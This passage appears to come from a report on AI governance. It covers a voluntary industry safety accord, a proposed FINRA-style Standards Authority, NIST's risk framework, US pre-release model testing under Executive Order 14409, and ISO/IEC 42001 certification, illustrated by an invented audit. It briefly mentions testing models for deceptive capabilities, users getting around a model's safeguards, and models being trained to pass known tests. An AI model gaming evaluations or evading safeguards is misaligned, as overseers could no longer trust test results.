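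The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for companies that miss a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the companies had enough at stake to behave well and would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The task force took a sterner tone in October, when it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That warning may make companies more careful, but the accord supplies no legal power to enforce it.

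NPR notes that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures in the accord. The accord's main addition is probably the common timetable, which makes it harder for one signatory to fall behind unnoticed.

### The planned Standards Authority and its model, FINRA

The accord leaves each company to write its own minimum standards, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a body that could write shared ones. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the plan, reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in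 2027, without government oversight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it would go further. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord five days after The Information's story, so they evidently object less to voluntary commitments than to a new regulator.

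The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors could help with the accord, under which each company picks its own auditor. The founders had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but part of the working group thinks the Center has too few resources for the job.

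It was also undecided which companies would be members. The Authority would define which models count as "frontier", and the founders did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear three leading companies could end up writing entry requirements for their competitors. The fear is reasonable even if the founders mean well, because testing that costs Google almost nothing could be a serious expense for a small laboratory.

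The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

FINRA gets this power from Congress. A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations that would regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. For decades a firm could choose not to join an association and deal with the SEC directly. In 1983 Congress required nearly all firms that do business with the public to join one. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business, so members hand over documents when FINRA asks for them.

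The government also limits what FINRA can do. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot legally use that much power without supervision.

As reported, the Standards Authority would resemble FINRA in who pays for it and who writes the rules, but it would have neither the legal power FINRA has over brokers nor the supervision FINRA is under. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders had not set out how it would enforce its rules. It could presumably expel a member, but that company could go on selling its models.

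In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body that would receive models up to thirty days before release and test them for dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, models would have to go through it before release in the United States. Making it mandatory would require the government, because a private organization cannot keep a non-member's product off the market.

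Even a body with legal power could have conflicts of interest if AI companies fund it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare such a body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms whose securities they rated. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, tries to limit industry influence by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board, though critics worry that the public members acquire conflicts of their own. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from funding the work of defining "safe", but would let them pay for shared testing equipment. They also warn that evaluators currently see a model only when its developer allows it, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

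### Fast rules without an outside sanction

The main argument for self-regulation is speed. CEN and CENELEC needed more than three years to produce one standard on quality management, while a developer can add a new risk to its framework as soon as its leadership agrees. The six signatories set dated milestones a little over two months after their two-page accord. For products that change several times a year, having a rough rule now may be more useful than getting a good one three years late.

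Companies also increasingly employ the people who can test a frontier model in a scientifically valid way, as the Council on Foreign Relations article acknowledges. There is no settled testing method for an outside regulator to adopt, so a government that set detailed thresholds today might write the wrong ones into law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord to the Associated Press by arguing that companies need room to innovate and that some of what they invent makes models safer.

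Both advantages help companies write good rules, but neither makes a company follow a rule that has become expensive. Companies can also remove rules as quickly as they add them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as easily as Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

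Trump replies that a serious accident would ruin the company responsible. That prospect gives developers a strong reason to avoid accidents that people would trace back to them, but a weaker reason to avoid small chances of very large harm, because a company can lose no more than its own value however many people it hurts. Rivals are also poorly placed to police one another, since they cannot see inside each other's laboratories.

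Self-regulation tends to work better when companies expect the government to step in if it fails. The usual cautionary example is the chemical industry's safety programme, which for years had no penalty for members that ignored it. The accord raises the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." But on the day he signed it, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", NPR reported. A company deciding in January whether to spend more on its controls has heard both statements, and Trump's promise is much clearer than the accord's mention of possible laws.

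## Government guidance for AI developers

Governments can also influence developers without passing a law, by publishing advice on how to build and test AI systems. A statute can require a hospital to use AI with reasonable care, but it seldom explains what that involves in practice. Guidance can describe methods for organisations to copy, and it gives people in different organisations the same words for the same problems.

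Guidance can become a benchmark once enough organisations have adopted it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects this to happen with a voluntary draft on AI and cybersecurity from NIST, the American standards agency. The firm's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could use the draft to judge whether a company was diligent. Texas already offers companies a legal defence tied to NIST's AI guidance.

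### NIST's framework, applied to a hospital warning system

Congress ordered NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it in January 2023. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the agency held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Its core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides these into 72 more specific outcomes.

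Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and warns nurses when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

- **Govern.** The hospital decides who is responsible for the system and how much risk it will accept. It might give one senior doctor the authority to switch the system off, and make sure that nurses can report bad alerts without getting into trouble. This function applies to all of the hospital's AI, while the other three deal with a particular system.
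- **Map.** Staff write down what the system is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. A missed case can kill a patient. A false alarm costs a nurse a few minutes, but after enough of them nurses start ignoring the alerts. Staff also note that the vendor trained the system on patients from other hospitals.
- **Measure.** The hospital runs the system on its own past records and counts the sepsis cases it catches, the false alarms, and any differences between groups of patients. When researchers at the University of Michigan did this with a widely used sepsis model, they reported in 2021 that it had missed two thirds of the cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.
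- **Manage.** The hospital acts on the results. It could change the alert threshold, try the system on one ward, or decide not to buy it. If it goes ahead, it keeps tracking the system's performance and has a way to shut it down.

This is a feedback loop, and a hospital that followed it honestly would probably catch a bad system. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The framework sets no limit on missed cases, so two hospitals could follow every step, get identical test results and reach opposite decisions.

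NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons, and more than 200 suggested actions. It doesn't set a level of capability at which developers of general-purpose models should stop. OpenAI's own framework is more explicit on that point.

### How NIST is revising the framework, and who uses it

NIST calls the framework a living document and is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

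NIST also publishes documents for particular uses of AI. In December 2025 it released the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile and gave the public 45 days to comment, National Law Review reports. In April 2026 it published a concept note on AI in energy, water and transport, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

There is good evidence that other institutions borrow NIST's vocabulary. Japan's AI Safety Institute worked with NIST on a "crosswalk", a document that matches the terms in the two countries' guidance, and the US State Department based its advice on AI and human rights on the framework's four functions. It is much harder to tell how many companies use the framework, or how thoroughly, because they do not have to register with or report to NIST.

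Evidence that the framework makes AI systems better is scarcer still. Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, has adopted the framework, and in June 2025 an outside firm attested that its practices were in line with it. A month earlier, a federal judge had allowed a group of older applicants to sue Workday together over claims that its software discriminated by age, which Workday denies. Neither event settles whether the software is fair, because the attestation concerned how Workday manages risk and the judge had not yet ruled on whether the software discriminated.

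### Testing models before release

The most important American guidance for frontier developers now concerns access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. This helped persuade the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing arrangement.

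The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes three things a developer may do:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, on the basis of classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
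2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days are the period before release to trusted partners, which can come earlier than public release. News reports often describe them as the period before public release.

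The order is vague about what the government may do with the results. Agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and the NSA uses them to decide which models are covered. Developers can expect confidentiality and limits on how agencies use their models, but the agencies decide the details. The order does not settle whether the NSA, which also spies on foreign computer networks, may use what it learns in its own operations. It gives no one the power to block a release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

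The agencies finished the arrangement by the start of August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the review, the developer's model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the public but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

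### Why the window shrank from 90 days to 30

A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump postponed a signing ceremony that month because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead. The version he signed less than two weeks later had the shorter window. The order does not explain the change, but the most likely reason is concern about speed.

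OpenAI released its Astra model about two months after GPT-5.6, so a 90-day review of Astra would have had to begin before GPT-5.6 reached the public. Developers might have declined to join a voluntary scheme that slow. But the 30-day maximum gives testers less time to find a dangerous capability, and a developer can offer even less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if the review is too short, the criteria are too narrow or major developers don't take part.

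### How voluntary is it?

The government also had other ways to stop a release. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the unpublished rules, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model.

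According to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026), a warning from Amazon that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards reportedly prompted the export controls. Anthropic agreed to strengthen the model's filters and work with officials on security, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The process, from the warning to the changes in the product, took less than three weeks. The sanction that made this possible came from export law, not from the voluntary arrangement, which did not yet exist.

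Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It opened the model to the public about two weeks later, on July 9. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), officials intervened because the model's capabilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but said in a statement quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

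*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) reported that by September OpenAI's Sam Altman was calling the review of Astra a "productive process". He may well have meant it, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now knows what happened to Anthropic in June, and that makes refusal riskier than the order's wording suggests.

### The problem with unpublished guidance

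Most guidance works because anyone can read it. The White House has not published its framework for testing AI models, so developers outside its meetings cannot follow it, and customers cannot tell what it means for a model to have been tested under it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Critics also fear that Washington is quietly deciding which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

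The reasons for keeping the tests secret do not explain why the rules for taking part are secret too. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help criminals. But the order requires agencies to classify only the benchmarking process, and Protect Democracy asked only for unclassified material, such as the terms of participation and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the arrangement (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month but later declined to hand over key documents.

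The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres assess the models, since they don't depend on AI companies for money, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take longer, but would let outside experts check classified work without making it public.

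### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

The British government took a similar voluntary approach but was more open about it. In 2023 it published five principles, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The medicines regulator would deal with the sepsis system, for example, and the data protection regulator with the patients' records. That year the government also set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with the developers' agreement. The institute began without any legal power to make developers hand over a model or to stop a release. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published reports on their tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so outsiders could see what the testers had tried.

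Japan has backed its guidance with a law. Two ministries issued guidelines for businesses in April 2024, and in May 2025 parliament passed an AI law that lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but the law sets no penalties for those that don't. Japanese officials therefore have a mandate to investigate what a company did, which NIST lacks, but they then rely mostly on persuasion and the risk of bad publicity.

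In China, guidance fills in the details of binding rules. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation based on documents up to 2024, characterises the Chinese model by its binding legislation and central planning. This is accurate but incomplete, because the legislation leaves much unspecified. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024, a national standards committee published a technical document that explains how to do the assessment. A company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of its training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer.

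The document was formally only guidance, but a company that ignored it had little chance of registering. It is far more explicit than NIST's framework, and an official can check compliance by counting. But the first category of risk it lists is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the political system. Precise, enforceable guidance steers developers toward whatever its writers want, which here includes censorship.

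### Claims that nobody checks

The main objection to guidance is that a company can claim to follow it without anyone checking. NIST does not audit or certify companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, but a statement such as "our practices align with the NIST framework" is hard to prove false because the framework has 72 outcomes and lets companies choose which to pursue.

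Defenders of guidance reply that agencies can revise it quickly and that it lays the groundwork for enforceable rules. NIST's record only modestly supports the claim about speed. The agency published its framework about a year and a half after its first request for information, which is faster than the European committees but slow compared with a frontier developer's release schedule. More than a year after the White House asked for revisions, NIST still describes the new version as in progress. Agencies designed the testing arrangement in 60 days, but without the public comment that helped make NIST's framework widely acceptable.

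There is better evidence that voluntary guidance can prepare for binding rules. In August 2023, when Chinese rules already required companies to label some AI-generated content, the standards committee published a voluntary guide on how to do it. In March 2025, the government issued detailed labelling rules and a mandatory national standard that builds on the guide's methods, such as a visible label for users and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Both took effect that September, about two years after the guide. Regulators therefore did not have to invent the methods, and companies had had time to try them.

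The United Kingdom did the same with internet-connected household devices such as cameras and baby monitors. In October 2018 the government published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for their manufacturers. The first was to stop shipping devices with the same default password, and the second was to give the public a way to report security flaws. Two years later, the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that fewer than one in five of the manufacturers it examined had a policy for handling such reports. Parliament then passed a law that turned three of the guidelines into legal requirements from April 2024, with fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

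The British case supports both sides. The code gave lawmakers tested wording and manufacturers advance warning of the binding rules. But it did little to change most manufacturers' behaviour in its first two years, and the binding version arrived five and a half years after the voluntary one. That delay may be tolerable for a camera with a weak password, but a frontier AI developer can release many generations of models in the same time.

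### When the government changes

Agencies can revise guidance quickly, but a new government can also quickly reverse it. President Biden signed an executive order on safe AI in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Less than a year and a half later, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service points out that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order. The emphasis had shifted from safety, which included keeping AI in line with human values, toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the administration's new stance as more cautious than the free hand it first gave the companies.

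Some of this is how a feedback loop should work. Officials changed their minds after seeing what Mythos Preview could do, and it would have been worse if they hadn't. The deletions from NIST's framework are harder to defend in this way, because the Action Plan's instruction concerned political themes and was not based on any finding that the advice had failed.

A company that expects government guidance to change again after the next election has a reason to wait before spending money on following it. NIST's framework is somewhat protected because Congress ordered it, so a president cannot abolish the mandate by executive order, although the White House can still influence the framework's contents. A hospital that is already checking whether its sepsis system works equally well for black and white patients can continue regardless of what NIST deletes from the framework, but its managers may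 find it harder to justify the cost.

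## How an AI management system is certified

NIST doesn't check whether companies that claim to follow its framework do so. A company that wants an outsider to check how it manages AI can apply for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. The auditors examine how the company makes decisions about AI, identifies risks and responds to problems, but they don't test its models.

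No law requires the certificate, as Bureau Veritas acknowledges in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), which advertises its own audits. The certificate also brings no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Companies get that presumption by following a harmonised standard once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, as it did with EN 18286 in October 2026. Companies mostly want the certificate because their customers ask for it.

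### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop, sell or use AI. A company first decides which parts of its business the management system will cover. Senior management then adopts an AI policy, sets objectives and makes specific people responsible for meeting them.

The company has to carry out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. In the risk assessment, it works out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be, using its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. In the impact assessment, it considers what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A bank that uses AI to score loan applications might note in its risk assessment that the model could become less accurate in a recession, and in its impact assessment it would consider what happens to a family that the model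 wrongly turns down.

The company deals with the risks by choosing controls, which are measures such as recording where training data came from, keeping logs, or giving staff a way to report concerns. Annex A of the standard lists 38 of them. The company may leave some out and add its own, but it must compare its choices with the list and explain them in a document called the statement of applicability. Management must also approve any remaining risk.

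Once the system is running, the company monitors it, audits it internally and reports the results to senior management. When the company finds a nonconformity, it must fix the problem, look for the cause and check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. It must also keep improving the system, though the standard doesn't set a pace.

Like NIST's framework, the standard leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. It sets no maximum error rate and no level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop.

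### An audit from start to finish

Certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers audits of all management systems, including those for quality and workplace safety. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for auditing AI management systems.

Tarnbrook is an invented company with 150 employees. It trains language models and sells a tool that summarises patients' records for doctors. It applies for a certificate that covers the development and sale of this tool but not its research laboratory, where it is training a much larger model.

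The certification body works out how many days the audit needs and which auditors have the right knowledge. Under ISO's (2025) rules, it must also ask whether Tarnbrook will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data. Tarnbrook doesn't want to show the auditors real patients' records. If the certification body thinks it can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

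The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents, including Tarnbrook's policy, its risk criteria, its statement of applicability and the results of its internal audits. They point out gaps and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit its offices, interview staff and check whether people do what the documents describe, though they can do some of this remotely.

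Tarnbrook's own procedure requires an updated impact assessment before every release, and Tarnbrook has released 40 versions of the tool in the past year. The auditors choose eight versions, ask to see their assessments, and find that one is missing. An engineer had released a version that wrote shorter summaries, and nobody had considered whether doctors might miss something the tool now left out.

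The auditors record this as a nonconformity. It is "major" if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, and otherwise "minor". A single missing assessment would probably be minor, but the nonconformity would be major if engineers routinely ignored the procedure.

Writing the missing assessment would correct this one case. Tarnbrook also has to take corrective action, which means dealing with the cause. It checks the other 32 releases and finds three more without an assessment. In all four cases the engineer had labelled the release a "small update", and the company's software let small updates through without approval. Tarnbrook changes the software to block any release that has no assessment.

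For a minor nonconformity, the certification body can issue the certificate once it has accepted the company's plan for corrective action. For a major one, it must first verify that the company has carried out the correction and corrective action. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

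The certificate lasts for three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter than the original audit and always covers internal audits, management's reviews and earlier nonconformities. At Tarnbrook, the auditors would check whether the software had blocked releases that lacked assessments. Before the three years are up, the certification body examines the whole system again for recertification. It can suspend the certificate of a company that leaves a serious problem unresolved, and eventually withdraw it or narrow its scope. It cannot fine the company or take its product off the market.

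The auditors were somewhat lucky to find Tarnbrook's problem. If four of 40 releases lack an assessment and an auditor picks eight at random, there is a 39% chance that all eight will have one. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, similarly criticises ISO/IEC 42001 audits because auditors sample the evidence and may never test some of the controls that a certified company lists. HITRUST has an interest in making this criticism, since it sells a competing AI security certificate for which it says assessors test every applicable control, but the criticism is correct. Sampling is less of a problem when a company responds as Tarnbrook did, by finding the other three missing assessments after the auditors found one.

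### Who checks the certification body

A customer can't easily tell whether a certification body did a careful audit. Accreditation bodies check this by reviewing the certification body's procedures and records and watching some of its auditors at work. The main ones in this market include the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and Accredia in Italy. Accredia (2026) reports that it spent 22,402 days on assessments in 2025 and managed 2,669 accreditations, of laboratories as well as certification bodies. That is about eight days per accreditation.

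Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under an international arrangement, so that a certificate issued under one country's accreditation is recognised in others. Certification bodies still obtain several accreditations, presumably because some customers prefer an accreditation body they have heard of. The British company BSI announced in November 2025 that it was the first to obtain accreditation from UKAS for ISO/IEC 42001, in addition to accreditation from the Dutch body, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). BSI has since added accreditation from ANAB.

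Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 as their criteria for judging an AI certification body. The standard requires each auditor to have at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems, as well as training and earlier audit experience. The team as a whole must understand the kind of AI that the client builds. It must also be able to trace any signs that the client's AI has seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. The certification body may not outsource the audit or advise the client on AI management, and it must have insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

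A year of AI experience isn't much for someone auditing a company that trains frontier models, although colleagues on the team may know more. Team leaders are also supposed to have experience of AI management audits, but until the end of 2027 they can substitute three audits of information security management. This exception is understandable, since the standard is new and someone has to do the first audits, but it means that a certificate issued today may come from a team whose leader has little experience of auditing AI.

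Some of the best-known certificates are older than these rules. Amazon Web Services announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025, six months before ISO published 42006. The original decisions relied on the general standard and whatever AI criteria the accreditation bodies had at the time. The companies' certification bodies have had to take the new rules into account since 42006 came out.

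Accreditation is also optional. HITRUST points out that unaccredited bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates too, and that buyers may struggle to tell how rigorous each certificate is. A buyer should at least check whether the certificate names an accreditation body.

Even when this arrangement works well, nobody outside the company has to test the model. The accreditation body examines the certification body, whose auditors examine the company's management system. The company's own staff do any testing of the model, and the auditors look at their records.

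### How many companies hold the certificate, and what it covers

The newest official count is the ISO Survey for 2025, which includes ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. It covers only accredited certificates that were valid on 31 December 2025. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), from Global ACI, the association that runs the international recognition arrangement, counts more than 3.28 million certificates for all the standards in the survey. About 2.95 million of them are for quality, environmental management and workplace safety. The remaining 330,000 or so cover all the other standards, including those for information security and AI, so the number for AI must be well below that.

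Other evidence suggests that the certificate is still uncommon. Anaplan, a software company that holds one, describes the list of certified organisations as short, though it has an interest in seeming exceptional. But the potential market is large, since a fifth of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from the Estonian standards body EVS.

Among large AI companies the certificate is more common, but its scope varies:

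- **Anthropic.** The certification body Schellman, which has ANAB accreditation, certified the company's AI management system, according to Anthropic (2025). The announcement does not say which products or research activities the certificate covers. Anthropic now lists it on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. A public register, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), also has an entry for it, but describes only the standard and not the scope.
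- **Amazon.** The certificate covers four cloud services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS reports that it completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.
- **Microsoft.** The certificate covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that includes OpenAI models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*.
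- **IBM.** The certificate covers the management system for the company's Granite family of open-source language models, report Gauthier and Leist, in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.
- **Google.** The certificate covers parts of the company's AI operations, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States.

It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA names it as a holder, but OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated in July, lists certificates for information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* doesn't list it either. OpenAI may have a certificate that it hasn't listed in either place, or CEPA may have meant Microsoft's certificate, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's service.

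These differences in scope matter because a company can get a certificate that covers the products it sells but not the laboratory where it trains its next model. A bank that buys access to a model through Amazon mostly cares about the product, but someone worried about what a frontier developer might build next cares more about the laboratory. That person can't tell from a press release saying the company "is certified" whether the audit covered the laboratory.

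The certificate that the Italian certification body ACM Cert issued to the consulting firm EY Advisory in April 2026 gives the date of the decision and describes the activities covered, which run from the design of AI systems to their monitoring and improvement (*Certificato*, 2026). It identifies the version of the statement of applicability only by date, so a customer would have to see the statement itself to find out which controls EY Advisory chose.

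### Certifying a company is not certifying its model

A certificate is good evidence that a company has a system for managing AI and that its staff followed it in the cases the auditors checked. CEPA points out that a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is unbiased. HITRUST adds that two certified companies can differ greatly in how secure their AI systems are.

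CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". The phrase fairly describes how companies use the standard in their marketing, but it could mislead someone who takes a trust mark to mean that a product is safe. To prevent this confusion, ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. A company that wants a mark on a product needs a separate product certification, and can use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of the evidence.

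A certificate also does not show that the company's attitude to risk is sensible. Anthropic said its certification provided "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks. Thirteen months later, it dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. There is no reason to think that this broke ISO/IEC 42001, which has no rule about when to pause. Under the standard, Anthropic would be expected to assess the risks of the new policy and have management approve it. The auditors' job does not include judging whether the new policy accepts too much risk.

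Certification also does little to make a company's intentions public. The standard requires managers to write down their AI policy and objectives, but they have to make the policy available to outsiders only "as appropriate", and they can keep the detailed risk criteria to themselves. An auditor might therefore know how much risk a developer has decided to accept when the people exposed to that risk do not.

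Defenders of management standards can reply that this is too much to expect of a certificate. A model that passes a safety test today may be replaced in two months, but a company with a good process can apply it to the next model. The company also has records and people responsible for them, so someone can find out why something went wrong. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a British company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards gave the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy, while detailed laws struggled to keep up with the technology.

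The invented audit of Tarnbrook supports this reply. A test of the tool's current version might have found that its summaries were excellent, but it would not have revealed that engineers could release a new version without anyone considering the consequences. By fixing its release software, Tarnbrook reduced the chance of a class of future mistakes, including ones that nobody had thought to test for. Most of the evidence on how often certification has this effect in real companies comes from older management standards.

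But a process of this kind only corrects departures from the company's own goals. Suppose Tarnbrook's management decides that it is acceptable for one summary in 500 to leave out a drug the patient is taking. If the real figure rises to one in 50, a well-run management system should detect the rise and bring the rate back down. It will not show whether one in 500 was too many to begin with. A hospital considering the tool should therefore ask for Tarnbrook's risk criteria and test results as well as the certificate. The certificate gives the hospital some reason to expect that Tarnbrook has both.

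## What existing AI certification schemes test

A hospital that wants evidence about an AI tool itself, and not only about the company behind it, can look for several other certificates. Some cover a finished product, some the data used to train a model, and some a person's knowledge of AI ethics. The evidence required also varies, from a developer's written explanation of its data licences to thousands of attempts by testers to make its product misbehave.

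| Scheme | What it covers | Main evidence | How long it lasts | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Records, interviews and site visits | Three years, with yearly audits | Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM |
| IEEE CertifAIEd (product) | An AI product | An assessor's evaluation against ethical criteria | IEEE's programme page gives no term | City of Vienna |
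| IEEE CertifAIEd (professional) | A person | Training and an exam | IEEE's programme page gives no term | People with at least a year's experience of using AI at work |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent | Adversarial tests and an audit of controls | 12 months, with quarterly tests | ElevenLabs, KPMG, Cursor, BlackLine |
| Fairly Trained | A model's training data | A written account of data sources and licences | One year | Bria, Beatoven.ai, 273 Ventures |
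| HITRUST AI security certification | The security of an AI system in use | Tests of every applicable control | One or two years | Companies that hold a general HITRUST certificate |
| AI Verify | An AI system | The company's own tests and answers | No certificate, so no term | DBS Bank, Singapore Airlines |

### IEEE's ethics mark

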